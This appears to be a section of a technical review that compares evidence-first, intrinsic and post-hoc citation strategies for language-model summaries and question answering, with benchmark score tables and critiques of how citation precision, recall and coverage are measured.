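| System | *PCoA*: citation F1 / claim F1 | *TRACSUM*: citation F1 / claim F1 |
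|---|---|---|
| Evidence first, writing from the evidence only | 70% / 63% | 76.6% / 67.8% |
| Evidence first, writing with the abstract in view | Not tested | 74.8% / 73.0% |
| Intrinsic | 67% / 66% | 71.9% / 71.2% |
| Post-hoc | 58% / 62% | 64.1% / 67.7% |

Both benchmarks now show that writing from the evidence alone gives the best citations but lowers claim F1 by about three points compared with the intrinsic strategy. This agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone because the experiments share little besides their subject and scoring. One prompts a large model and the other trains a small one. The references in *PCoA* come from a person who chose the evidence first, while most of those in *TRACSUM* come from a model that wrote its summary first. The way the references were made therefore can't be the only reason evidence-first does well on citations.

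In *TRACSUM*, the system that writes from the evidence alone has almost the same claim F1 as Sum-Then-Track, which adds citations afterwards. The evidence-only system omits more of the reference content (67.1% claim recall, against 81.2%), while Sum-Then-Track adds more from outside it (58.1% claim precision, against 68.4%). A reader who needs every adverse event might therefore prefer Sum-Then-Track for its higher recall.

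The two versions of Track-Then-Sum also show how much the citation score depends on the summary. They use the same tracker and cite the same sentences, but their citation F1 differs by 1.8 points. That difference can come only from the summaries, because a sentence that supports one summary may not support the other. The same effect could explain a good part of prior-retrieval's three-point lead in *PCoA*. If so, the evidence-first system scores higher than the intrinsic one mainly because its summaries stay closer to the sentences it chose, rather than because it chose much better sentences.

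### The same content, cited before or after writing

In both medical benchmarks, the post-hoc system writes a different summary from the others, so its citations are added to different text. Guan removed most of this difference by testing two versions of CAMS, the claim-based news pipeline. Both use the same claims, clusters, selection and writing model. The normal version cites cluster identifiers as it writes. In the post-hoc version, the model writes without identifiers, and an entailment model then searches the same pool of clusters for evidence for each sentence.

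The test covers 5,622 sets of news articles, averaging 2.8 articles each. The scores are computed without reference summaries. The table also includes two systems that Guan ran on the same articles, but they differ from CAMS in more than the order of their steps.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall | Cited spans per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMS | 84% | 81% | 1.8 |
| CAMS with citations added afterwards | 79% | 78% | 1.3 |
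| Method of Slobodkin and colleagues (evidence first) | 76% | 78% | 1.6 |
| Citing passages while writing | 59% | 70% | 1.0 |

Adding citations afterwards lowered precision by five points and left 11% of sentences uncited because no cluster scored above the threshold. It also found fewer sources for each claim, because the search tends to return only the best-matching cluster even when the model wrote the sentence from several.

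Guan concludes that choosing the evidence first guarantees that every sentence has a citation but does not improve accuracy. However, the five-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Guan gives no interval for it, but the interval for the eight-point lead over Slobodkin and colleagues' method on the same articles runs only from seven to nine.

The five-point lead in precision may still have a cause other than order. Guan doesn't list the final check for unsupported sentences among the parts that the two versions share. Without this check, the precision of normal CAMS falls from 84% to 77%, slightly below the post-hoc version's 79%. If the post-hoc version ran without the check, the check could account for the whole lead. But the entailment search is also a kind of check, because it doesn't cite clusters that score too low, so comparing 77% with 79% isn't quite fair either. The effect of order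 on precision in this test is therefore small, and its direction is uncertain.

Precision covers only the citations that a system gives, so the uncited sentences, which are probably the hardest to match, don't lower it. Recall should count them as failures, yet the post-hoc version's recall is only three points lower than that of normal CAMS. Its cited sentences must therefore have had support at least as often as the sentences in the normal version. No human ratings confirm this, because Guan left the post-hoc version out of the human evaluation.

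### Is the search at fault, or the summary?

The post-hoc strategy can fail in two places, the summary and the search for evidence, and each needs a different remedy.

*PCoA* can't separate the two, but the scores in *TRACSUM* show signs of both. The claim precision of Sum-Then-Track is the lowest of the three systems, so the fault lies partly in its summaries. A straying summary leads to extra citations, however, and this system doesn't cite too much. Citation recall and precision count the same correct citations here, so recall divided by precision shows how many sentences the system cites for each one in the reference:

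62.2 / 66.4 ≈ 0.94

The figure suggests that Sum-Then-Track cites slightly fewer sentences than the references do, unlike the post-hoc system in the GEN0101 example. The figure is approximate if the published scores are averages over cases.

The tracker's low citation recall is also unlikely to be due to the summaries. They cover more of the reference content than the other systems' summaries do, so it should be easy to justify citing the evidence for that content. Yet the tracker finds only 62.2% of the reference citations, compared with 72.6% for End-to-End. It evidently misses sentences it should have found, perhaps because the summary combines several of them and no single one is similar enough to it to reach the threshold.

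CAMS is the better test of the search, because its post-hoc version starts from a summary that already keeps to selected claims. There the search works well, with precision three points higher than that of Slobodkin and colleagues' method, which chooses the evidence first. The remaining problems are mostly uncited sentences and missed sources, which fits the low citation recall in *TRACSUM*. So the search seems to be responsible mainly for missing evidence, while many of the apparently wrong citations in *PCoA* probably come from summaries that stray and from a score that penalises the evidence for them.

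This is consistent with the experiment by B and colleagues, in which the same search found better support for paraphrased extracts than for ordinary GPT-3.5 summaries. On the news articles, the two kinds of summary overlapped about equally with human-written ones, scoring 10.4 and 11.5 on ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. The extracts' better support therefore didn't come from covering less, but the smaller search pool could still explain the difference.

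The CAMS result may not hold for trial abstracts. The reworded claims in CAMS are easier to match than raw sentences full of abbreviations. News articles repeat the same facts, so a search that misses one source may still find another, whereas an abstract may give a dose only once. Unlike *PCoA*, Guan's scoring doesn't penalise citations for irrelevant content.

A more direct test would be to run the citation search from *PCoA* on the summaries that its prior-retrieval system wrote. If the search scored close to the 70% that prior-retrieval achieved with its own citations, the post-hoc summaries would account for most of the 12-point gap, whereas a score near 58% would mean that the search accounts for it.

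## Why does irrelevant content get in, and does hiding the rest of the source keep it out?

Irrelevant content, such as the docetaxel in a summary of the intervention, differs from a hallucination because the source supports it. Claim precision counts both as errors, so a low score doesn't show which of them a system produces.

### How much of the excess has support?

The support scores that Chu and colleagues report in *MAPLE* can be used to estimate roughly how many of the subclaims without support in the reference were supported by a cited sentence. For GPT-5.2, at least 24.6% of all subclaims had support in a cited sentence but not in the reference. They make up at least 63% of its subclaims without support in the reference.

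The share of subclaims not supported by a cited sentence varies little across the 11 models, from 11% to 17%, while the share not found in the reference ranges from 22% to 39%. The models therefore probably differ much more in how much supported extra material they add than in how much they invent. These averages don't separate irrelevant additions from relevant details missing from the reference.

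The unsupported share isn't a hallucination rate either. In *PCoA*, 89.7% of DeepSeek-V3's subclaims about funding agreed with the human summary, but the cited sentences supported at most 70% of them. So about a fifth of these subclaims must have matched the human summary and still counted as unsupported. The model may have cited the wrong sentence, or the judge may have missed the support. The human summaries also had some unsupported subclaims. For most aspects, the annotators' cited sentences supported at least 81% of their subclaims.

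### Does access to the whole text cause the drift?

A common explanation for irrelevant content is that a model strays from the aspect it was asked to summarize when it can use the whole text. Chu and colleagues suggested this in *TRACSUM*, after seven of the eight language models they prompted scored higher on claim recall than on claim precision.

If that explanation is right, hiding the rest of the abstract should raise precision. The two versions of Track-Then-Sum test this. Sum-Then-Track adds a third case, in which the summariser receives the abstract with no sentences selected.

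| What the summariser receives | Claim recall | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole abstract only | 81.2% | 58.1% |
| Whole abstract and selected sentences | 79.8% | 67.2% |
| Selected sentences only | 67.1% | 68.4% |

Supplying the selected sentences alongside the abstract raised precision by 9.1 points and lowered recall by 1.4 points. Then hiding the abstract raised precision by only another 1.2 points, which could be chance with 700 test cases, and lowered recall by 12.7 points. So access to the whole text doesn't seem to do much harm as long as the model is told which sentences to use.

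Chu and colleagues think precision held up because the prompt included an instruction not to take new information from the abstract. Training may also have helped, because this summariser learned from examples how to use the abstract without doing so. A model that is only prompted might take more new information from it.

Part of the gain in recall comes from abbreviations. In the radiation therapy trial mentioned earlier, the only sentence the tracker selected uses "RT" without explaining it, so only the summariser with the abstract could spell it out. That summariser scored higher because TRUE handled the abbreviation poorly, so the real gain in recall may be smaller than 12.7 points. Neither summary gave the type of melanoma, which was in a sentence the tracker had missed. In this case, at least, the summariser with the abstract used the abstract to explain the selected sentence but not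 to add a missing fact.

Even with the rest of the abstract hidden, 31.6% of the subclaims were not in the reference. Some of the selected sentences were the wrong ones, and others covered more than one aspect. For example, sentence 4 of the lung cancer abstract lists both the primary and the secondary endpoints, so a system that selects whole sentences can't give the summariser one without the other.

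### Marking the evidence in other tasks

Marking evidence without hiding the rest of the source is an older idea than these benchmarks. *Controlled Text Reduction* (2022) defined a task in which a system writes a coherent text from marked spans and uses the rest of the document only to connect them. *SelfElicit* (2025) does something similar for question answering, by putting text markers around the important sentences and telling the model to read them carefully.

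In *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) directly compared marking important spans with hiding the rest of the text. They trained a small model to mark the spans, using only the score of a larger model's answers as feedback. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the small model could mark at most 15% of the text.

| Input to the answering model | Exactly correct answers on HotpotQA |
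|---|---|
| Full text, no marks | 55.6% |
| Full text, trained marks | 60.6% |
| Full text, random marks | 52.1% |
| Marked spans only | 52.5% |

The last row somewhat understates how well hiding can work, because the small model had been trained to mark text, not to cut it. When Li and colleagues trained a selector specifically for cutting, the score rose to 56.3%, still well below 60.6%. Random marks gave worse results than no marks, so marking helps only if the selection is good.

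Hiding worked better for product recommendations, where the model receives a customer's long history of reviews, most of it noise. The right product was among the top ten suggestions in 2.26% of cases with the plain history, 2.74% with only the marked spans, and 2.88% with the full history and the spans marked. *Say Less, Mean More* (2025) also found that removing the text around the evidence can make answers significantly worse, in tests on two sets of questions with three models.

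These experiments support the finding that hiding text has a drawback, but they provide little evidence about irrelevant content, because their scores only measure whether the answer or recommendation is right. For summaries, the evidence that marks keep out unwanted material comes mainly from *TRACSUM*.

### The aspects with the most excess

In *PCoA*, the amount of excess content depends heavily on the aspect. The table shows DeepSeek-V3's scores on seven of the 16 aspects when it cited while writing. Citation precision here is reference-based.

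| Aspect | Claim recall | Claim precision | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 76.3% | 26.5% | 29.7% |
| Findings | 52.0% | 30.2% | 13.6% |
| Secondary endpoints | 87.6% | 45.3% | 37.8% |
| Outcomes | 60.6% | 49.7% | 32.7% |
| Intervention | 61.6% | 67.7% | 56.9% |
| Adverse events | 75.0% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| Funding | 99.2% | 89.7% | 59.5% |

The comparator summaries contain most of what the annotators wanted, but almost three quarters of their subclaims are content the annotators didn't want. A likely reason is that trial reports describe the control group by contrasting it with the treatment group, often in the same sentence, so the model reports both. This can't explain all of the unwanted content, because the cited sentences failed to support at least 30% of the comparator subclaims.

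For findings, recall is low too, so the model often writes something else in place of the right content instead of adding to it. The annotation guidelines distinguish findings, such as the conclusion that one treatment improved survival, from outcomes, such as a five-year survival rate of 34%. Both are results in ordinary language, and a model that gives survival rates when asked for findings will lose precision and recall. It will also cite the results sentences, while the annotators mostly cited the conclusion near the end, which would explain the very low citation precision.

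Chu and colleagues attribute the low precision for outcomes to the amount of relevant information. An abstract may report survival, response rates and several comparisons between groups, but the guidelines require only an endpoint and its value. If the annotator reports overall survival and the system adds the response rate, the response rate counts as an error even though it is an outcome. Some of the low precision therefore reflects different choices about what matters, and hiding other sentences wouldn't change that.

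*TRACSUM* has no comparator or findings aspect, but outcomes again had the lowest claim precision (48.7%), followed by interventions (51.0%). These scores come from the system that selects evidence first and keeps the abstract, so selection doesn't remove the problem for aspects with many relevant sentences.

### Required fields and permission to abstain

One remedy is to tell the model exactly what a summary of each aspect should contain. The guidelines for *PCoA* already include such a list for the annotators:

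| Aspect | Required information |
|---|---|
| Comparator | Name and administration |
| Outcomes | Endpoint and value |
| Adverse events | Event and value |
| Randomisation | Ratio and groups |

This list is a minimum, so it prevents omissions but not additions. To keep out irrelevant content, the prompt would also have to exclude everything not on the list. The *MAPLE* prompt for the intervention comes close by excluding sentences that only describe eligibility, outcomes, conclusions or the control treatment. Claim precision was higher in *MAPLE* (61% to 78%) than in *PCoA* (54% to 67%), but *MAPLE* also used newer models, so it isn't clear whether the prompt helped.

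A list of fields can cause errors if the document doesn't contain all of them. In *CARPAS*, Tian, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of aspects that only partly fitted the document. In their example, a company's earnings call covers revenue, gross margin, new products and a customer, but the list contains revenue, gross margin, government grants and factory construction. The model should correct the list before it summarises.

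The models tended to follow the list instead. They covered more aspects when the list was longer, and on average the number they covered was off by at least one. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a small model to estimate how many aspects a document covers, and included the estimate in the prompt. This cut the error in the number of aspects by 72% on synthetic earnings calls and by 82% on synthetic press conferences. On documents built from real earnings calls, the similarity between GPT-4o's summaries and the references rose from 61.0 to 71.4 on BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings. Asking the language model for its own estimate didn't help.

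The size of the gain may not carry over to other documents, because every document in the experiment covered four to eight aspects and the small model learned from documents made in the same way. But the experiment suggests that models need help deciding how much to write, even when they can recognise the right topics.

A system that summarises one aspect at a time should abstain when the source doesn't cover that aspect. If a model isn't allowed to abstain, it has to write something about funding even when the abstract doesn't mention it. It might invent a sponsor, or it might report the trial's registration number, which would be useless even with a correct citation.

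Chu and colleagues allowed the answer "Unknown" in *TRACSUM*. This is usually the right answer for treatment duration, which had the highest claim precision (81.4%) and recall (92.2%) of the seven aspects. This suggests that the system usually abstained when it should have, but the averages include both correct abstentions and good summaries. A system that abstains too readily would also omit information the reader needs. Abstention can't keep docetaxel out of a summary of the intervention, because the abstract does describe an intervention.

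### Self-planned highlights

In long documents, the model also has to choose which of many relevant points to include. *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (Du, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) makes this choice a separate step that needs no training. The model first lists 30 key sentences. In a new call, it receives the list and the full document, with an instruction to focus only on the listed points. As in *TRACSUM*, the evidence is marked and the rest of the document stays visible, but here the model chooses the evidence itself.

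The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on 300 government reports from GovReport. FactScore is the share of individual facts in the summary that the document supports, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

| Method | ROUGE-L | SummaC | FactScore | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in one step | 43.1 | 48.0 | 90.0 | 491 |
| Highlights and summary in one call | 38.8 | 46.5 | 85.7 | 407 |
| Highlights first, summary in a new call | 47.2 | 65.7 | 91.1 | 709 |

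Listing the highlights and writing the summary in one call gave worse results than using no highlights, so the separate call mattered. It isn't clear how much more faithful the two-call summaries are. SummaC rose by almost 18 points but FactScore by only one, and for the larger Qwen3-32B FactScore fell slightly, from 90.3 to 90.0. SummaC scores are higher for text that stays close to single source sentences, so some of the increase may come from wording rather than greater faithfulness.

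The summaries also became 44% longer. The highlights seem to have helped the model include more of the right material, but none of these scores directly measures how much irrelevant content it included.

On QMSum, a set of meeting transcripts, the same model gained only 0.4 points on each of ROUGE-L and SummaC, though FactScore rose from 81.6 to 86.3. In one example, the reference summary covers an industrial designer's advice on batteries, materials and buttons for a remote control. The summaries with and without highlights both also discuss fruit-like designs and speech recognition.

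The selection was probably too broad to prevent this. Thirty sentences are a lot for a four-sentence summary. The prompt also asked for exactly four sentences, while the reference needed only three. In *TRACSUM*, by contrast, the tracker chooses sentences for one aspect, and the reference summaries cite fewer than two sentences on average. A separate selection step can keep irrelevant content out only if it selects for the question and is allowed to return very little.

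## Does the ranking hold for long documents and question answering?

The medical benchmarks use abstracts of about 14 sentences, and the model always receives the text that contains the evidence. In a long document, the evidence could be in many more places, and in question answering, a search program may have to find the sources first. Choosing evidence first can still improve citations in these settings, but post-hoc citation ranges from the best method in a test to almost useless.

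### Five ways to cite a long document

*Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) compared five approaches on six collections of documents, including research papers, contracts and US government reports. The documents average 1,300 to 8,500 words, depending on the collection.

Three of the approaches are the familiar strategies, with a retriever doing any separate searching. In the evidence-first version, the retriever picks passages that match the question, and the model writes from those alone. The other two approaches are the post-hoc and intrinsic strategies applied to a document that a retriever has cut to ten passages.

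The table shows average evidence quality. For three collections, this is the share of statements that the cited passages support. For the others, it is the F1 between the cited passages and those chosen by annotators.

| Model | Evidence first | Intrinsic | Post-hoc | Intrinsic, shortened | Post-hoc, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.0 | 60.3 | 47.2 | 57.0 | 45.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.0 | 52.3 | 48.3 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
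| Flan-T5-XL (trained for the tasks) | 54.8 | 68.3 | 57.2 | 67.5 | 57.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 26.3 | 46.2 | 32.0 | 47.2 |
| Longchat 7B | 36.3 | 10.5 | 40.5 | 17.2 | 39.2 |

Large models and the small trained one did best when they cited while writing. The two small models that were only prompted did better with a retriever, because they often failed to follow the citation instructions. All these models are now old, and in the later test of 18 models by Buchmann and Gurevych, even models with three billion parameters nearly always cited the right document when one document was enough. The case for giving small models a retriever is therefore probably weaker today.

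Evidence-first came last for the three strongest models, unlike in the medical benchmarks. But its retriever returned a fixed number of passages, two for every collection except one. Going by those settings, the model had to summarise a government report of about 8,500 words from two paragraphs. Only 27% of the statements in GPT-4's summaries of such reports were supported.

Two paragraphs are usually enough to answer the questions about research papers, and here choosing evidence first again improved the citations but made the answers worse. The cited paragraphs supported 83% of GPT-4's answers with evidence first, compared with 76% for the intrinsic strategy, but the answers scored 56 instead of 68 against the references. The 83% excludes questions that the model declined to answer, and the evidence-first system was worse at recognising which questions couldn't be answered from the paper.

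On the government reports, post-hoc citation had the best support for every model. With Flan-T5-XL it scored 90%, compared with 71% for citing while writing. With GPT-4 the scores were 63% and 62%, which is effectively a tie because the test used only 100 reports. Buchmann and colleagues think post-hoc citation does well here because a summary repeats much of the document's wording, which makes its evidence easy to find.

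The scoring also helps post-hoc systems, which lost points in the medical benchmarks for straying from the requested aspect and for superfluous citations. These summaries are general, so they have no requested aspect to stray from, and a superfluous citation doesn't lower the support score.

### Evidence first with newer models

A more recent question-answering experiment is consistent with the medical results. In *CAGE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions and retrieved documents. In the intrinsic version, each model answered and cited in one run. In the evidence-first version, a small trained model listed the points that the documents support and linked each point to its documents. The large model then wrote one sentence per point, citing the linked documents. If the list was empty, the system declined to answer.

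| Questions | Model | Citation F1: intrinsic / evidence first | Correctness: intrinsic / evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | GPT-5.5 | 70.7% / 92.3% | 66.2% / 61.4% |
| ASQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% / 94.5% | 70.5% / 65.3% |
| ExpertQA | GPT-5.5 | 49.8% / 89.2% | 46.7% / 32.9% |
| ExpertQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.8% / 90.9% | 47.7% / 36.7% |

On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists in 32 fields, both the gain in citations and the loss in content are larger than on the medical benchmarks. One reason for the loss in content is that the small model didn't keep the supporting evidence in about 15% of cases, and the large model couldn't recover it.

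Another likely reason is that correct facts from outside the documents can improve an answer to a question, even though they make it harder to cite, whereas a summary shouldn't contain them. On ASQA, the documents didn't support 38% of the individual facts in GPT-5.5's ordinary answers, compared with 7% when the evidence came first. Some of those unsupported facts were probably correct and came from the model's training.

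The comparison doesn't isolate the order of the steps, because Yan and colleagues trained the evidence model for this task but only prompted the large models. To test whether removing irrelevant documents was enough, they used a small writing model and kept the selected documents but removed the links between points and documents. The average of the citation, correctness and refusal scores on ASQA fell from 69.9% to 52.6%, so the links seem to matter.

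### The case for post-hoc citation

Saxena and colleagues instead recommended post-hoc citation as the default for high-stakes work. They tested four intrinsic and four post-hoc methods, all but one with Llama 3.1 8B. The four datasets were ALCE, questions about long texts (LongBench-Cite), sentences from scientific papers (REASONS) and factual claims to verify (FEVER).

The two most important scores are "correctness", the F1 of citation precision and recall, and "coverage", which they define as the share of the reference citations that appear in the response. The table compares the most elaborate method of each kind.

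| Dataset | Intrinsic: correctness / coverage | Post-hoc: correctness / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 21% / 37% | 42% / 75% |
| FEVER | 94% / 27% | 77% / 74% |

Saxena and colleagues argue that people who make important decisions need evidence from many sources, so high coverage with reasonable correctness is more useful than near-perfect correctness with low coverage. They would reserve the intrinsic strategy for strict checks of single claims. Their human raters also preferred the post-hoc outputs. Every claim had proper support in 78% of the post-hoc answers and 69% of the intrinsic ones.

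The FEVER figures don't fit the definitions, however. If *F* is the F1 and *P* the precision, recall is *FP* / (2*P* − *F*). Recall is lowest when precision is perfect, so an F1 of 0.937 requires a recall of at least

0.937 / (2 − 0.937) ≈ 0.88

Saxena and colleagues report a recall of 88.1% for this method but a coverage of only 27.2%. Recall is defined as the share of reference citations that the system finds, which is almost the same as coverage, so the two scores must be calculated on different sets of cases or from different counts.

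Recall may cover only the claims for which the model gave a citation. That could explain the results on FEVER, but not those where coverage is far higher than recall. On REASONS, one intrinsic method had a recall of 2% and a coverage of 95%. Coverage is a poor basis for recommending a strategy if it can be that high when almost every reference citation is missing.

The post-hoc label is doubtful too. The published prompt for the simplest post-hoc method has the model answer, insert citations and return the result in one response, which is the intrinsic strategy as defined here. On ALCE, this method scored 88% for correctness without retrieval, while post-hoc citation with retrieval scored 34%. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that retrieval improves citations more than anything else. The human ratings average over all the methods, so they can't show whether the timing of the citations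 made the difference.

The fairest comparison is between the two methods that add ordinary retrieval to the same model.

| Dataset | Intrinsic: correctness / coverage | Post-hoc: correctness / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9% / 34.0% | 34.0% / 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7% / 57.7% | 9.3% / 78.0% |
| REASONS | 28.2% / 80.2% | 27.2% / 81.4% |
| FEVER | 76.9% / 70.2% | 67.1% / 75.4% |

The post-hoc strategy has the highest coverage on all four datasets, but the intrinsic strategy has the highest correctness on three of them. The post-hoc strategy is also slower on every dataset except FEVER.

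Even this comparison isn't entirely equal, because Saxena and colleagues had to adapt each dataset to the strategy it wasn't designed for. On FEVER, the post-hoc system attaches a citation to a finished claim, while the intrinsic system has to write the claim again. On REASONS, the intrinsic system rewrites an existing sentence and picks a citation from a list of titles. Neither dataset tests what happens when a post-hoc system adds citations to a summary that it wrote badly itself.

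### Documents and exact passages

Yeginbergen and colleagues tested whether models can cite both the right document and the right passage in it. Their system, FullCite, puts a document number and a word-for-word quote after each claim. It has three settings:

- In the baseline, the prompt asks for this format and nothing enforces it.
- In the constrained setting, a program allows only tokens that fit the format and, within a quote, only words that continue the text of the cited document.
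- In the setting they call "posthoc", a program repairs inexact quotes, as described earlier.

The last setting repairs citations made during writing, so it isn't the post-hoc strategy. To test that strategy, they included a separate system in which Gemma 3 12B writes an answer and a retriever then searches the documents for evidence. The table compares this system with FullCite using the same model. The first number is the F1 for documents and the second is the F1 for passages.

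| Setting | ASQA | ExpertQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.2 / 12.4 | 42.2 / 16.0 | 36.6 / 28.8 |
| Constrained | 39.4 / 30.0 | 56.1 / 27.3 | 38.9 / 20.8 |
| Repaired quotes | 53.2 / 41.8 | 44.2 / 30.1 | 43.4 / 20.9 |
| Post-hoc retrieval | 93.7 / 75.1 | 82.5 / 32.7 | 47.4 / 16.8 |

Post-hoc retrieval scores highest in almost every comparison, but its lead depends on how many documents it has to search. ASQA has an average of 1.6 documents per question, ExpertQA 3.3, and BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions, 5.0. The document score falls as that number rises. Yeginbergen and colleagues also removed about 850 ASQA and ExpertQA questions whose documents didn't state the evidence explicitly, and explicit evidence is easier for a retriever to match.

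These scores compare the citations with the evidence for the question, not with what the answer says. A retriever with only one or two documents to choose from can easily find the right document for a wrong answer. On ASQA, the post-hoc citations had an average similarity of 43 to the claims they were attached to, compared with 73 for the repaired quotes. High similarity doesn't show that a quote supports its claim, though, and Yeginbergen and colleagues warn that writing the two together probably inflates the similarity.

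The stricter settings also return a refusal instead of an answer if there is still no valid citation after three retries. On ASQA this happened for 41.7% of questions with repaired quotes and 56.6% with constrained output, compared with 0.2% in the baseline. If refusals counted as zero, the average document score with repaired quotes could be at most about 58, but the two models tested average 67. The scores therefore probably leave out many of the refusals, and a user would get fewer cited answers than the scores suggest.

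### Why the rankings differ

Summarization and question answering differ most in whether the model has the evidence when it writes. A model writing a summary has the source in its input. In a survey of methods that draw on outside sources, Schreieder and colleagues found that those that add citations after writing are mostly for question answering. Many of these methods, such as PostCite, have the model answer from memory.

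Adding citations afterwards can work very poorly. For Qwen 2.5 7B on ASQA, Yan and colleagues list citation F1 scores of 4% for PostCite and 18% for a similar baseline, compared with 75% when the model cites the documents as it answers. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) describes the better of the two baselines, which uses an entailment model to look for support in just five retrieved passages.

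Answering from memory works better when the collection is large and the scoring is generous. Wang, Tan and colleagues (*MedCite*, 2025) had GPT-4o answer biomedical questions from memory, then attached the three best matches from 24.6 million PubMed documents to each statement. Citation recall was 80% and precision was 81%. A document counted as a correct citation even if it supported only part of the statement, and recall was based on whether the three documents together supported it.

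The other main difference is how extra citations affect the score. They don't affect a score that only measures whether a statement has support, but they lower precision and F1. Post-hoc systems that always return a fixed number of passages therefore do well on support scores and badly on precision and F1.

In Buchmann and colleagues' experiment, the retriever returned two paragraphs even for medical papers in which about one was relevant, so a system that found the right one would usually score only 67%. But GPT-4 scored 24% on those papers when citations were added afterwards, so the search must also have missed most of the evidence. The answers in that test are a single word, which gives a retriever much less to match than a summary sentence does.

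### Research reports

Research assistants that search the web and write long reports have to find their evidence and combine many documents. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions from a set of 130. All the models cited while writing, so the experiment compares models rather than citation strategies. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

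| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of cited links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the share that supported the stated facts ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who checks only that a link opens and the page is on topic would miss most of these errors.

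The method may make the citations look worse than they are. If a passage has one citation at the end, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, even if the model didn't mean it to cover them all. Like the medical benchmarks, it also tests each citation separately, which can reject good evidence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions another benchmark of research reports, in which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The two benchmarks used different systems and different rules, so we can't attribute the gap between their results to the models alone.

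More searching was associated with less reliable citations. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations with supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models with too many sources confuse facts from different ones. The tables omit the number of citations at each limit, which was probably small with only two calls.

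Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through three open-source research systems, in which several programs driven by language models pass notes to one another. Steps that condensed a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the cases sampled. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the step that summarised all the documents from a search had errors in 62% of its sentences. The difference suggests that results from single abstracts understate the errors to expect in reports that combine many sources.

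In AI-Q, the program that writes the final report normally works from notes on several documents. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes with excerpts from the cited pages. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, with no clear change in report quality. The test had only 50 questions and the standard errors for recall were about four points, so the gain in recall could be due to chance.

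## How exactly can models point to the supporting phrase?

Even a correct sentence citation can leave the reader searching within the sentence. Sentence 4 of the lung cancer abstract names the primary endpoint and then three secondary ones, so a reader checking the primary endpoint has to pick "progression-free survival" out of the list. This is why Chu and colleagues, in *MAPLE*, ask for contributory phrases as well as sentence numbers.

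### Two tests for a phrase

As the task definition requires, a valid phrase appears in a cited sentence, apart from trivial formatting differences, and is quoted or paraphrased in the summary.

For the second test, an embedding model compares each word of the phrase with every run of one to three words in the summary. A word counts as reflected if its similarity to any of these runs reaches 0.7, and the phrase passes if at least 80% of its words are reflected. For example, "pembrolizumab 200 mg intravenously every 3 weeks" has seven words. If the summary leaves out only "intravenously", six words match (86%) and the phrase passes, but if it leaves out "every 3 weeks", only four match (57%) and the phrase fails.

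This tolerance lets some errors through. "Lenvatinib 20 mg orally once daily" has six words, so if the summary gives the dose as 10 mg, five of them still match (83%) and the phrase passes. A valid phrase doesn't guarantee that the summary has the right number, though it does show the reader the right number.

Phrase precision is the share of the model's phrases that pass both tests, regardless of what the annotators marked. Phrase recall is the share of the annotators' phrases that closely resemble a phrase the model copied from a cited sentence.

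### Measuring the reading saved

Chu and colleagues also estimate how much less the reader has to read:

reading saved = 1 − (tokens in the valid phrases) / (tokens in the sentences they come from)

In the lung cancer example, sentence 2 has 21 words and the two expected phrases together have 13. Measured in words instead of tokens, the saving is 1 − 13/21, or 38%. A model that marked only "lenvatinib" would save 95% but leave out most of the evidence, so the measure means little without phrase recall. The measure also ignores cited sentences that contain no valid phrase, even though a careful reader would still have to check them.

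Citing one or two sentences shortens the text to check from about 306 words, the length of an average abstract, to about 32. With the best models, marking phrases shortens it by about another 70%, to about 10 words. Most of the total reduction therefore comes from citing sentences.

### Eleven models, one prompt

| Model | Citation F1 | Phrase precision | Phrase recall | Phrase F1 | Reading saved |
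|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90.3% | 90.6% | 79.2% | 84.5% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.6% | 86.6% | 75.7% | 80.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.4% | 88.4% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.7% | 86.7% | 72.5% | 79.0% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.6% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.6% | 68.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 89.7% | 89.5% | 69.8% | 78.4% | 67.5% |
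| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 82.7% | 71.5% | 76.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 83.6% | 62.6% | 71.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 73.1% | 61.1% | 66.6% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 69.5% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 67.8% |

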